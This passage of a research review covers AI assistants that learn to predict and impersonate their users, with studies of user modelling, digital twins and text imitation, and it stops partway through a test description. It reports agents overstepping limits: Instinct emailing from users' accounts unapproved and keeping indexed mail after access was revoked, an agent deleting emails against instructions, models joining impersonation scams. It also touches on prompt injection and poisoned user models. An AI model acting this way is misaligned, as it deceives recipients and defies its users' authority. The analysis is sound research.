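# AI assistants that can predict their users well enough to impersonate them

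## What long-running assistants learn, and what counts as impersonation

A long-running assistant is an AI agent that keeps memory across sessions and acts for one user over weeks or years. It runs on the same kind of language model as an ordinary chatbot but can also operate other software, so it can send an email as well as draft it. Over months of errands, it sees how the user writes, what they buy, and whom they answer at once or put off. It may learn to predict the user, and if it predicts them well, it can also produce answers and prose that others would recognise as theirs. Identity checks, approval requests and consent all rely on the assumption that a response in someone's name came from that person.

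Such assistants are already on sale. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) describes using Instinct daily, an assistant from Spear Street Technology that users reach through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Instinct tracked flight prices, chased airlines for missing points, collected insurance quotes, built a wedding invitation and summarised Bhatia's Gmail inbox every morning. At times Bhatia almost forgot that Instinct was not a person.

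What the assistant sees depends on what the user connects. Under Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), that may include emails and private messages, calendars and documents, card details, passwords for other accounts, voice recordings, precise location, and health information from booking a doctor's appointment. The company also logs keystrokes, clicks and cursor positions on its own services. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), points out that an agent with access to several parts of a user's life can infer things the user never disclosed in any of them, such as financial distress or cognitive decline. The assistant also gains another example of what the user accepts each time they approve a draft or rewrite it first.

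### From screenshots to statements about a person

An assistant's user model is whatever it has stored or learned that lets it predict its user. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) presents one made of plain English sentences, so a reader can follow it from start to finish.

When the user types or clicks, the system takes a screenshot, and a model that can read images describes what has changed and what the user seems to be doing. A filter then compares this description with what the system has already stored about what the user tends to disclose, and blocks anything the user would not expect it to keep, which should include bank passwords.

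A second language model turns whatever passes the filter into statements about the user. It gives each one a short justification, a confidence score, and an estimate of how soon the statement will go stale. If a friend's wedding invitation appears on the screen, the statement that the user has an invitation gets a confidence of 1.0 because the invitation is visible. The statement that the user needs to buy or rent a suit gets 0.4 because it is inferred. The system then searches for older statements on the same theme and revises them in light of the new one. In one example, an older statement that the user looked at ice cream recipes while writing had a confidence of 6 out of 10, as did a new statement that the user sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The system produced a revised statement that ice cream recipes regularly distracted the user, and gave it a confidence of 10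 out of 10.

Shaikh and colleagues then put an assistant, Gumbo, on top. From the wedding, an apparent lack of formal clothes and a student's budget, Gumbo proposed a search for cheap suit rentals and carried it out. To decide whether a suggestion is worth an interruption, it weighs four quantities: the probability *p* that the user will value the suggestion, the benefit *B* if so, the cost *F* of a useless interruption, and the cost *M* of silence when help would have been welcome. It interrupts when

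*pB* − (1 − *p*)*F* > −*pM*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*B* + *F* + *M*).

With *B* = 5, *F* = 4 and *M* = 1, for instance, Gumbo speaks up whenever *p* exceeds 0.4. The language model estimates all four quantities from the user model, so an error about the user can distort both its forecast and its estimate of how bad a mistake would be. Shaikh and colleagues did not let Gumbo take irreversible steps, such as ordering the suit.

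Eighteen people each gave the system 200 of their own emails and judged a sample of the resulting statements. They marked 76% as correct, including every statement with the top confidence score. Simpler versions, without the search through older statements, were correct almost as often (73% and 74%), so most of the accuracy came from the language model reading one email after another. The full system's confidence scores better reflected how likely it was to be wrong. In a second trial, five people ran Gumbo on their computers for five days and rated 79% of the sampled statements correct. One received a plan for moving house that accounted for the roommate, the budget, the date and the user's worry about the move, although half of the conversation with the roommate was not in English.

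The samples are small, and the five people in the second trial were acquaintances of the researchers or friends of friends. The percentages also measure only whether people recognise a description of themselves as true, which is narrower than prediction. A system may correctly describe someone as an engineer who dislikes the job and still fail to predict how that person would answer a sister's email.

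### Where a user model lives

A user model can take the form of notes, retrieved records or trained weights. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant built partly on the General User Model, with versions that use each. Coco's notes are a list of rules that the language model reads every time it runs. During one author's week with the system, the rules became more specific. By the second day, Coco had a rule that a visible "TODO" often meant an opening for help. By the fifth, it offered help only if the user was filling in the item, not scrolling past it. Its records are time-stamped observations, each linked to the statements it supports, and Coco searches these records when a task calls for them. An alternative version stores what it learns in a LoRA adapter, a small set of trained weights added to a language model.

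Coco learns all of this from the user's reactions. It stores the moment as a success when the user accepts an offer of help, and as a failure to correct when the user dismisses it. Ten people used the version with written rules for a week, and its score for well-timed offers rose from 0.199 to 0.515, where 1 would mean offering help whenever the user wanted it and never otherwise. The score is probably a little too high, because a missed opportunity counts only if the user went on to ask for help.

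The form in which an assistant stores what it learns matters once the user wants to take that information back. A person can read, correct and delete notes, but anyone else who gets hold of them can copy them just as easily. A persona file, a portable summary of someone's traits and style that another agent can load, is a user model in this form. An assistant can also keep records after the user disconnects the account they came from. Claire Vo, a founder of AI products, disconnected Instinct from her Google account in August 2026, and three hours later it summarised emails it had indexed earlier, according to *Incident 1675* (2026) in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, Instinct was still reading inboxes after users had revoked access. The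 database gives a narrower and better-supported account, in which Instinct had kept copies of emails, the last of them dating from before the disconnection.

Information is hardest to remove once a model has been trained on it, because the weights don't store it as a separate entry that can be deleted. Unless users opt out, Instinct trains its models on their information, except for data from Google Workspace. The opt-out is not retroactive, and the company may keep using models it has already trained.

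### Delegation, impersonation and forged acts

Delegation means that an assistant acts for the user while remaining identifiable as someone or something else. An assistant impersonates the user when it acts so that the recipient takes the act to be the user's own. A forged act is an impersonation that the user did not authorise.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues published in January 2020 as RFC 8693, distinguishes delegation from impersonation for computers. Both involve a token, a piece of data that one program shows another to prove what it may do. Suppose that program A needs something from service C on behalf of user B. In delegation, A presents its own credentials with a note that it is acting for B, and the token typically carries information about both parties. In impersonation, A presents a token that identifies only B, so for C's purposes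 A is "indistinguishable from B".

Jones and colleagues use "impersonation" without implying wrongdoing. A server can grant the right to impersonate for a narrow purpose, a limited time, or a single use. The word therefore doesn't specify whether the user agreed, so forgery needs a separate term.

When an assistant emails a person through a connected Gmail account, Google can tell that an outside program submitted the email, but the reader sees only the user's name and address. The email is delegation from Google's side, but the definitions above count it as impersonation because they go by the intended recipient.

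When the assistant drafts a reply and the user reads it and presses send, the user is acting on their own behalf, so this is neither delegation nor impersonation. The wording may still mislead a reader who infers from the style that the user wrote it.

Suppose a user leaves a standing instruction to accept any meeting request from their own team, and the assistant sends the acceptances from the user's address without showing them to anyone first. Colleagues will take these for the user's own replies, so the assistant is impersonating the user, but with the user's authority as far as the instruction extends. Whether the instruction covers a request that commits the user to three days in another city is a matter of interpretation, which no definition will settle.

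An email that the assistant signs as an AI working for the user is delegation, provided the recipient can see the signature. If the user never permitted the email, the assistant has overstepped, but it has not impersonated the user, because the recipient knows an AI wrote it.

A reply sent in the user's name without any authority is a forged act, even if it is harmless and the user would have agreed to it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026) describes what appears to be a real case, reported by Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures. It says that on 21 August 2026, Instinct sent an innocuous email from her connected account without checking with her. Stanton said this broke her trust, and she cut off the assistant's access to her email. Spear Street Technology later said that it took early users' security concerns seriously and had made changes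 to prevent some actions. The entry relies on one news article's account of Stanton's report, and it doesn't mention a label telling the recipient that an assistant wrote the email. If there was no label, the email was a forged act. The OECD monitor lists the Instinct reports as a hazard, one step short of an incident, because it found no documented harm.

Bhatia, who signed up the following month, had a similar experience. Instinct sent a reply to a company's press representative while Bhatia was still working it out.

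Neither email required skill at imitation, because Instinct had access to the user's account, which identified the user as the sender. A good user model matters more when account access isn't enough, such as when a suspicious recipient asks something that only the user should know.

### Four sources of risk

Stanton and Bhatia each encountered an assistant that exceeded its authority. Bhatia has since told Instinct always to ask for permission, which is sensible, but Instinct may not always follow the instruction. In February 2026, a security researcher at Meta reported that her agent had deleted emails even though she had told it to recommend deletions and wait for her approval (Genasci Smith et al.). The agent ran on the open-source framework OpenClaw.

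The provider poses a different problem, because the assistant may be working as the provider intends. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of Amazon's shopping agent, which uses a customer's full shopping history to recommend and buy products. Amazon does not tell customers how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives. Such a company can estimate which offers a customer will accept, and it profits when they do. Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to impose a duty of loyalty on the developers and deployers of such agents, requiring them to put the user's interests first within the task.

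Outsiders can target a user by hijacking the assistant, for instance through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent will read. Something similar happened in the email trial of the General User Model. One participant had received a phishing email, and the system mistook its contents for the participant's own interests, with fairly high confidence. That email wasn't aimed at the user model, but Shaikh and colleagues warn that an attacker could mislead the model deliberately and so alter the behaviour of every application that relies on it.

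The other way is to steal the user model and imitate the person from elsewhere. Shao and colleagues warn that the context such systems retain could expose a user's habits and preferences to malicious parties, though they cite no thefts. Both research teams recommend keeping the user model on hardware the user controls, which considerably reduces the risk from the provider but offers less protection against a thief who breaks into the user's laptop.

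Finally, the user may want the assistant to pass as them, for example to answer a manager on a Friday afternoon or to keep up with relatives. The user has authorised this, so it isn't forgery, but it misleads the recipient. Safeguards that work against the other three can fail here because the user is on the assistant's side and will hand over the password or the phone if a check requires it. A mandate, meaning a signed record of what the user has allowed within stated limits, would help to expose an assistant that overstepped, but this user would gladly sign one that permitted the impersonation. A safeguard visible to the recipient would help more, and South (2025) recommends roughly that in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation. South observes that agents now often act indistinguishably from their users, and argues that they should instead prove what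 the user has delegated to them while remaining identifiable as separate.

### The three jobs of a user's input

A user who types "yes, send it" gives the assistant evidence that they are there (identity) and tells it what they want (information). They also make the sending their own act, for which they can fairly be held responsible (authority).

South similarly separates authenticating the agent, authenticating the human user, and recording the user's intent to delegate particular permissions, all of which a service has to do when it deals with an agent. In older software, clicking a button gave a fairly clear record of intent. People instruct agents far more loosely, with a voice message or a forwarded thread, and leave the agent to work out how much they have permitted. Someone who forwards twenty emails with the words "deal with this" has given the agent plenty of information but left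 it very unclear what the agent is allowed to do.

Bhatia's unfinished reply shows how the three differ. Bhatia was composing the message through Instinct, so identity was not in doubt. The draft already contained much of what Bhatia meant to tell the press representative. But Bhatia had not yet told Instinct to send it, however well Instinct might have predicted the final wording.

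## How well a user's answers and choices can be predicted

An assistant that has seen half of a user's reply could try to guess the rest. The closest evidence on how often it would be right comes from experiments in which researchers give a language model a great deal of information about a person and compare its answers with the person's own. The model's success rate means little without two other rates for comparison. The first is how often a guesser who knows nothing about the person would be right by always giving the most common answer. The second is retest agreement, which is how often people give the same answer when researchers ask them the same question again later.

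Retest agreement is a rough upper limit on a model's accuracy, since a model can hardly be expected to predict people's answers much better than they repeat them when asked again. A model can exceed this limit somewhat, because someone who says yes nine times out of ten will give the same answer on two occasions 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time.

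### Survey answers after a two-hour interview

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,052 American adults individually. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours, starting with their life story and moving on to subjects such as race and experiences of arrest. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire about attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

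The current version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic. Opus reads what the researchers collected about a participant and answers new questions as that person would. The researchers kept the target question out of this material, and they dropped 27 survey questions that closely resembled something in the interview. That left 150 questions, with these results:

| Source of the prediction | Correct answers | Share of the distance from the most common answer to retest agreement |
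|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | – |
| The most common answer | 59.3% | 0% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 67% |
| Model fine-tuned on interviews and surveys | 75.2% | 79% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The interview and survey together raise the prediction score from 59.3 to 72.8, about two thirds of the way to 79.5. Demographic details such as age, race and party barely raise it above 59.3.

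A simulation could do fairly well just by giving everyone sensible, ordinary answers. To check for this, Park and colleagues also had Opus answer with no information about the person. The demographic simulations agreed with these generic answers 75% of the time and with the real person's answers only 61% of the time. The simulations that used the interview and survey agreed with the generic answers 64% of the time and with the person's answers 73% of the time, so they do capture differences between individuals, at least on questions of this kind.

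The models seem to predict answers by fairly ordinary reasoning. In their interviews, participants stated the answer to about one in ten of the scored questions and gave some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

Such inferences need little material. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A bullet-point summary that kept the facts but not the participant's way of speaking scored 68.7%. A short persona file could therefore hold most of what these predictions require. However, *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026), from the University of Chicago's business school, notes that summaries did worse than full records in another large dataset, and suggests that the organisation of the information matters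 as well as the amount.

Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model with public weights, has the highest score before retest agreement is taken into account. The researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further) on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the same questions it was later tested on. Opus had no such examples. A company with many users could train a model this way, because it sees how thousands of people respond to similar requests. A thief with one stolen persona file would have to find such examples elsewhere.

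Other papers usually quote a different figure, 85%, from the project's first version in 2024. That figure is the accuracy of the interview simulations divided by the participants' retest agreement, not the share of answers the simulations got right. The same calculation on the current figures gives 87% for interviews and 75% for always choosing the most common answer, which requires no knowledge of the individual.

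Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, and a fourth holds equity in it. The team designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards. They have not released the interviews, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the main test.

### Choices with money at stake

In the economic games, however, two hours of interview did not help Opus predict participants' choices, such as how much money to share with another player or contribute to a common pot. On a scale from 0 to 1, the demographic simulations missed the participants' choices by 0.27 on average, and the simulations with interviews and surveys missed by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everybody misses by 0.28. Participants repeating the games differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21, so more accurate predictions were possible.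 The fine-tuned model reduced the error to 0.24, though it gave nearly everyone the same answer.

Opus favored the option that earns the most money more than the participants did. Park and colleagues suspect that interviews show how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

*Words or Deeds?* (2026) supports this suspicion with data from 42 people who talked with AI agents during multi-round games. Given a player's earlier decisions in the game, language models correctly predicted the player's next decision 73% of the time in rounds where the player announced a choice. Adding the conversation from the current round raised this to 74%. The models also gave too much weight to what people said. For players who had already broken their word, the models still put the chance of cooperation at 49% after reading the broken promise,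 but these players cooperated 29% of the time.

An assistant is better placed than an interviewer to predict a user's answers and choices, because it sees what the user does as well as what the user says. Park and colleagues propose adding records of observed behaviour to the interviews, and mention the General User Model as a reason to expect some improvement.

### Being right about people in general

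*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports much less encouraging results from a broader set of questions. The researchers used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. They gave a language model all of each person's answers, then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people, covering 164 outcomes such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

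The accuracy of each prediction is one minus its error as a fraction of the answer scale's length. If a person chooses 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicts 6, the accuracy is 0.833. The simulations averaged 0.748, only slightly more than the 0.746 from demographics alone. A model with no personal information averaged 0.734, and random numbers averaged 0.629.

For each outcome, Peng and colleagues also checked whether people who gave higher answers than others had simulations that did the same. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match in this respect, and 0 would mean none. The average was 0.20, roughly as strong as the relationship between height and intelligence, compared with 0.145 for demographics.

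The first version of Park's study reported much higher correlations, but it calculated them across questions for each person. This is an easier test, because nearly everybody gives high answers to some questions and a model can learn which ones. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee a low error. In the current version, the demographic simulations' personality scores correlate 0.73 with participants' traits, but their average error of 0.65 on a five-point scale is no better than assigning everyone the average personality.

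*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains why a simulation can look very good on one measure and very poor on another. The paper reanalyses four public datasets, including the one from Peng's studies, and compares a language model with a baseline that always predicts the item mean, the average answer people give to a question. The baseline beat the language model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

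They then split each answer into parts:

answer = item mean + deviation

deviation = stable signal + noise

stable signal = person signal + question-specific signal

Suppose people rate a proposed tax at 60 out of 100 on average, and one woman rates it at 85, a deviation of +25. If researchers asked her many times, she would average 80, so 20 points of the deviation are stable and the other 5 are noise from that one occasion. Suppose she also tends to answer every question 4 points higher than other people do. Those 4 points are her person signal, and the remaining 16 are her reaction to this tax in particular.

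Estimating how much of a deviation is noise requires repeated answers, and participants in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. Using 49 of these questions and 2,057 people, Ahn and colleagues estimated that noise makes up 38.8% of the variance in deviations. The person signal, a general tendency to answer high or low, makes up 6.4%, and the question-specific signal makes up 54.8%. Most of what is stable about a person's answers therefore concerns particular questions.

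The language model recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the question-specific signal. The person's own earlier answer, which the model never saw, recovered 58% of the question-specific signal. So people are much more predictable than these simulations suggest, if the predictor has the right information.

Some of the failure may come from how the model uses its information. Ahn and colleagues also applied ridge regression, a standard statistical method, to the records used for the simulations. It accounted for 15.35% of the variance in deviations in Twin-2K-500, compared with 5.28% for the language model. The regression had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same question, but its result shows that the records contained more predictive information than the model extracted.

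The model's predictions were weak, but they did capture some differences between individuals. When Ahn and colleagues matched each participant in Peng's studies with somebody else's predictions, the variance explained fell from 4.44% to almost nothing.

Two studies from autumn 2026 found a similar gap between predicting groups and predicting individuals. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 12 behavioural studies with Twin-2K-500 participants. The simulations could reproduce an experiment's average effect while providing little information about who differed from the average. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) gave 14 models a profile of each of 100 Lithuanian employees, made up of 11 facts such as age, education and years in the job. Every model predicted the employees' survey answers less well than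 a simple tally of how other people had answered. This second result is weak evidence about assistants because the profiles contained little that any method could use. Even a regression trained on them beat the tally by only 1.0%.

### Questions the user has already answered

Park's simulations did 13.5 points better than guessing the most common answer, while the ones that Ahn and colleagues examined did worse than guessing the item mean. The studies used different models and scoring, which must account for some of this difference. The main reason is probably that Park's interviews were more relevant to the questions. People telling their life story mention their jobs, their religion and often their politics, all of which the General Social Survey covers. A personality test is much less useful for predicting whether someone will trust a hiring algorithm.

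The results within Twin-2K-500 fit this explanation. On ten questions about support for particular policies, the model recovered about a quarter of the question-specific signal. On 29 other questions, it recovered less than 1%, although there was nearly as much signal to recover.

Fine-tuning a model on how people answer some questions does not seem to teach it much about how they will answer others. Fine-tuning raised Qwen's accuracy in Park's study, where the training data included other people's answers to the target questions. In Twin-2K-500, it reduced the share of variance that the model recovered as question-specific signal from 5.67% to 0.52%. In a third dataset of 210 experiments, one fine-tuned model accounted for 7.57% of the variance in deviations on experiments from its training and 0.73% on new ones.

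An assistant that has already seen its user answer a question is therefore probably much better placed than any of these simulations. This is an inference, because none of these experiments tested a real assistant with months of its user's decisions. But the 58% from a single earlier answer gives some idea of the advantage, and further answers should increase it. If the noise on each occasion is independent and the user has not changed, then on Ahn's estimates the average of *n* earlier answers would recover

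54.8 / (54.8 + 37.5/*n*)

of the question-specific signal, where 37.5 is the part of the noise that varies from question to question. One earlier answer gives 59%, very close to what Ahn and colleagues observed. Three give 81%.

This reasoning applies only to questions that recur. An assistant may see its user turn down early meetings twenty times in a year and become very good at predicting the next refusal. But real requests vary more than survey questions do, and an early meeting the user would accept may look like the ones they turned down. If the user's estranged brother writes for the first time in ten years, the assistant has no earlier answer to use and has to infer one from what it knows about the user in general.

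An assistant can also improve its user model by finding out where the model went wrong. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) had a model write a description of a user from a real conversation with an AI. A second model used the description to play the user, and a judge compared the imitation with the original and listed the faults. The first model then rewrote the description. On the judge's ten-point scale, the score rose from 3.41 to 4.93 after one round and to 6.10 after ten. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, since the first model had seen the conversation that the second was trying to reproduce. However, Mehri and colleagues also trained a model to write better descriptions from the start, and these helped with tasks that the descriptions had not covered. A long-running assistant gets this kind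 of correction without extra work whenever its user does something it did not expect.

### The next action on a screen

Much of what an assistant might do for its user is the next thing the user would have done anyway, with no question to answer. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) trained a system named LongNAP to predict such actions in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*. Shaikh also led the work on the General User Model, which takes a related approach.

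The data consists of 1.9 million screenshots, covering about 1,800 hours of screen time, from the phones of 20 people over four weeks in March and April 2021. A model that can read images turned the screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions, each covering about 15 seconds. LongNAP reads the last 16 descriptions and predicts the next eight, or roughly two minutes of phone use.

LongNAP first writes a brief guess about what the user is doing and searches its memory for similar guesses and observations. It then uses the results to revise the guess and writes out the eight actions it predicts. For example, if a researcher has just opened the reviews of a paper, the search may show that this person puts off writing and likes to divide work among co-authors over the messaging app Slack. LongNAP might then predict that the researcher will look through the experiment results and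 send the co-authors a list of tasks. During training, a second language model scores how closely the prediction matches what the user did, on a scale from 0 to 1, and LongNAP learns to favour the reasoning that led to higher scores.

The researchers trained a separate copy of LongNAP for each person on the first two weeks of that person's data and tested it on the last. They counted a prediction as well aligned if it scored at least 0.5, which means it had broadly the right actions but got some details or the order wrong. LongNAP's predictions were well aligned 17.1% of the time. When it made 20 predictions for the same moment, at least one was well aligned in 36.3% of cases.

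The similarity among the 20 attempts also gives a measure of LongNAP's confidence. In the most confident tenth of cases, 26% of predictions were well aligned. More confident predictions are therefore more likely to be right, but an assistant that acted on even these would get the sequence wrong about three times in four.

Some people were much easier to predict than others, with each person's average score falling between 0.30 and 0.46. One of the two easiest to predict used the phone almost exclusively to fill in online surveys. A single success rate hides this variation, and someone with a very regular life may be far easier to imitate than the average suggests.

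LongNAP's scores may be too high, because the model that judged the final test also supplied the scores in training, and LongNAP might have learned what that model in particular scores highly. Two of the researchers therefore compared predictions themselves, and preferred LongNAP's in 79% of its match-ups with other methods. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that their results understate what the method can do, because LongNAP runs on a small model with seven billion parameters and they ran out of budget while its scores were still improving.

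Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *NextMe-800*, tried larger models and a longer record. One volunteer wore camera glasses for 126 days, recording almost 800 hours of video, and six other people recorded for a week. The researchers asked leading models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for three guesses about what the person would do next, and kept the best. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models scored between 0.32 and 0.34, while repeating the last action scored 0.19. For the next ten actions, the models scored 0.18 or 0.19, against 0.14 for repetition.

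The extra months of history helped little. Scores levelled off at around 50 recent events, and for the smallest actions they fell when the model was given more history. DeepSeek scored slightly higher on the next action when it could also search the person's earlier records (0.342 against 0.333), but Gemini did as well with only the 50 recent events. Meng and colleagues think one reason is that people constantly interrupt what they are doing because they notice something, and a written history of their actions doesn't record what they noticed.

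LongNAP gained more clearly from its memory. On a subset of five users, its score fell from 0.38 to 0.32 when it couldn't search that memory. But its designers had trained it to search, while the system in Meng's study was a general-purpose agent. An assistant with a year of records may therefore have only a modest advantage over one with a week of records, unless it has learned which parts to look up.

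### Comparing the results, and the age of the models

The 73% accuracy for survey answers and the 17% for a minute or two of phone use can't be compared directly, because random guessing does much better on the surveys. A survey question offers a few options, and random guessing gets 35% of them right. The possible sequences of eight actions on a phone are practically endless, so random guessing would get almost none right. The 17% also depends on how close a prediction had to be to count as a match, and a stricter threshold would have lowered it.

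The other figures differ just as much. Peng's 0.748 gives partial credit for near misses, which is why random numbers score 0.629. The correlation of 0.20 measures only whether the model puts people in the right order, not whether its answers are right on average. Ahn's tenth is a share of one component of the variance, and Meng's 0.34 is a similarity between descriptions. Phone use has no ceiling to compare with, because nobody can live through the same afternoon twice to show how consistently they would behave. None of these numbers is the chance that a friend would mistake the assistant for its user, which takes a different sort of test.

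A recent paper may report results from old models. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, November 2026) had models fill in a personality questionnaire after reading a person's Facebook posts. The posts did not consistently improve the answers, and the predictions often stayed close to the middle of the scale even for people with extreme traits. But the models included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which were several generations old by then. The main simulations in Ahn's analysis ran on GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, or on older models.

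Direct comparisons give little support for the idea that newer models predict people much better. On the data from Peng's studies, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro accounted for less of the variance in deviations than GPT-4.1 did. Wang and colleagues found that newer models improved some measures but did not reliably provide more information about individuals. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared successive releases in ten product lines on how closely a whole simulated sample resembled the real one. The newest release scored clearly lower than an earlier one in five lines and clearly higher in none. Developers mostly train their models to write code, solve problems and follow instructions, which does not necessarily make them better at predicting what a particular person will say.

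Accuracy has depended more on the information a model has about the person than on the choice of model. In Park's study, Opus scored 12.4 points higher with the interview and survey than with demographics. With the same interviews and surveys, Qwen3.5-27B scored 69.0% before any fine-tuning, less than four points behind Opus. Someone who stole a good record of a user would not need a leading company's model to use it.

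## Imitating how a user writes

An assistant may correctly predict that its user will decline an invitation, but it still has to decline in words the user might have chosen. Its reply can go wrong in style (phrasing, length, punctuation and habitual expressions) or in substance (the memories, opinions and facts it contains). A message in the user's usual lower-case shorthand will still seem odd to a sibling if it mentions a holiday the user never took.

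Developers mainly adapt a language model to one person through fine-tuning or retrieval. In fine-tuning, they cut off each of the person's old conversations just before one of that person's replies, then adjust the model's weights to make the actual reply more probable. In retrieval, the system searches the old messages for passages related to the current conversation and adds them to the model's input, without changing the weights.

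In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried fine-tuning and retrieval on ten years of one volunteer's private messages. Asked what films and shows the volunteer liked, the fine-tuned model gave a short reply in the right tone, naming two genres and asking the same question back. The model with retrieval alone mentioned *The Lord of the Rings* but sounded less like the volunteer. The model that combined the two methods replied, "Mostly sci-fi, like Interstellar. How about you?"

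Across the whole test, fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, while retrieval helped most with questions about opinions and preferences. This is probably because habits of style appear far more often than stated preferences. A habit such as leaving out full stops shows up in nearly every message, so thousands of training examples reinforce it. The volunteer may have named a favourite film only twice in ten years, which hardly affects the model's weights, but a search can find those two messages. Retrieval does less for style because a model trained as an assistant tends to keep its own polished style whatever messages it has just read.

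### Three tests with people who know the target

The largest test is by Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *IMPersona*. They recruited 114 judges who each knew at least one of 12 targets. Each judge chatted by text for three minutes with either the target or an imitation, then gave a score from 1 (definitely an AI) to 7 (definitely human). Some conversations began with a general topic, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and others with a personal one, such as a favourite holiday. The system typed at the target's usual speed so fast replies would not give it away.

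The prompted models received one sample chat of 15 to 38 messages to copy. For the others, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with public weights, on the target's message history for less than $5 of computing. Most systems also had a memory. To build it, a language model condensed old conversations into short notes, grouped related notes, and summarized each group in a broad statement, such as that the person had competed in quizzes from 2018 to 2020. During a chat, the system searched these statements and retrieved the notes behind any that seemed relevant.

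| Who was replying | Chats in which judges took it for the person | Score on general topics | Score on personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 5.4% | 2.33 | 1.82 |
| o1, prompted, with memory | 12.5% | 1.77 | 2.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 25.0% | 2.79 | 3.06 |
| Llama, 500 training examples, with memory | 25.4% | 3.08 | 2.53 |
| Llama, 4,000 training examples, with memory | 35.1% | 2.81 | 4.11 |
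| Llama, full history, no memory | 42.1% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| Llama, full history, with memory | 44.4% | 3.19 | 4.17 |
| The real person | 70.5% | 4.39 | 5.05 |

The judges expected to meet AIs and judged real friends to be human in only 70.5% of chats, so the best system's 44.4% should be compared with that figure rather than with 100%. Memory raised the Llama model's score on personal topics from 3.50 to 4.17 but had no effect on general ones, which fits the division that Guo and colleagues describe. Memory's effect on the overall rate, about two points, is too small to distinguish from chance.

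Prompted models were too enthusiastic, even when they got the personal details right. Fine-tuned models sometimes changed the subject abruptly, perhaps because people text in response to events outside the chat, which the training data doesn't show. Judges who rarely texted the target had trouble telling the models from the real person, even when they were close friends or siblings.

Asking "Are you AI?" did not work because the models stayed in character. Judges did much better when they asked about a current event, such as the recent Super Bowl halftime show, or where the person was at that moment. These questions would be less reliable against a long-running assistant, which may have the user's calendar and precise location and can usually look up the news.

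Shi and colleagues also found that every model they tested would eventually impersonate its target as part of a scam. In one example, Claude posed as a son or daughter with a concussion from a car accident and asked their mother for help with medical bills.

Guo and colleagues tested single replies instead of conversations. For each of 60 questions, judges saw the volunteer's real answer mixed with answers from five imitations, and ranked them by how likely the volunteer was to have written each one. Seven of the judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years. The other five were strangers who had read a short profile of the volunteer's work, education and background.

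The friends ranked the real answers first more often than any imitation. The strangers preferred one of the imitations to the real answers by a clear margin. That imitation came from a version with memory but no fine-tuning, a type that did badly with the friends. When asked about big cities and small ones, for example, the volunteer simply answered "Big cities" and gave a reason. The version that the strangers liked best leaned towards big cities but added that it sometimes wanted the quiet of a small town, and judges ranked it last among the imitations on this question. This suggests that the strangers liked that version because its balanced answers sounded like a reasonable person, which was all they could check for.

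In the third test, the imitation competes directly with a human. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) calls this test the Personal Imitation Game. A judge chats for up to ten minutes with two players who both claim to be the same person, then decides which one is telling the truth. The three work on an imaginary problem, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The rules forbid personal questions unrelated to the task, because a question about a birthday present, for example, would immediately reveal the real person.

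Thirty people first played the game without AI, in groups who knew each other well. The judge picked the right player in 17 of 30 rounds, hardly better than chance. The researchers then built a system to imitate the lead author. It ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, without fine-tuning, and drew on 434,085 messages the author had exchanged with 2,949 people, along with a personality test, a description of the author's writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography.

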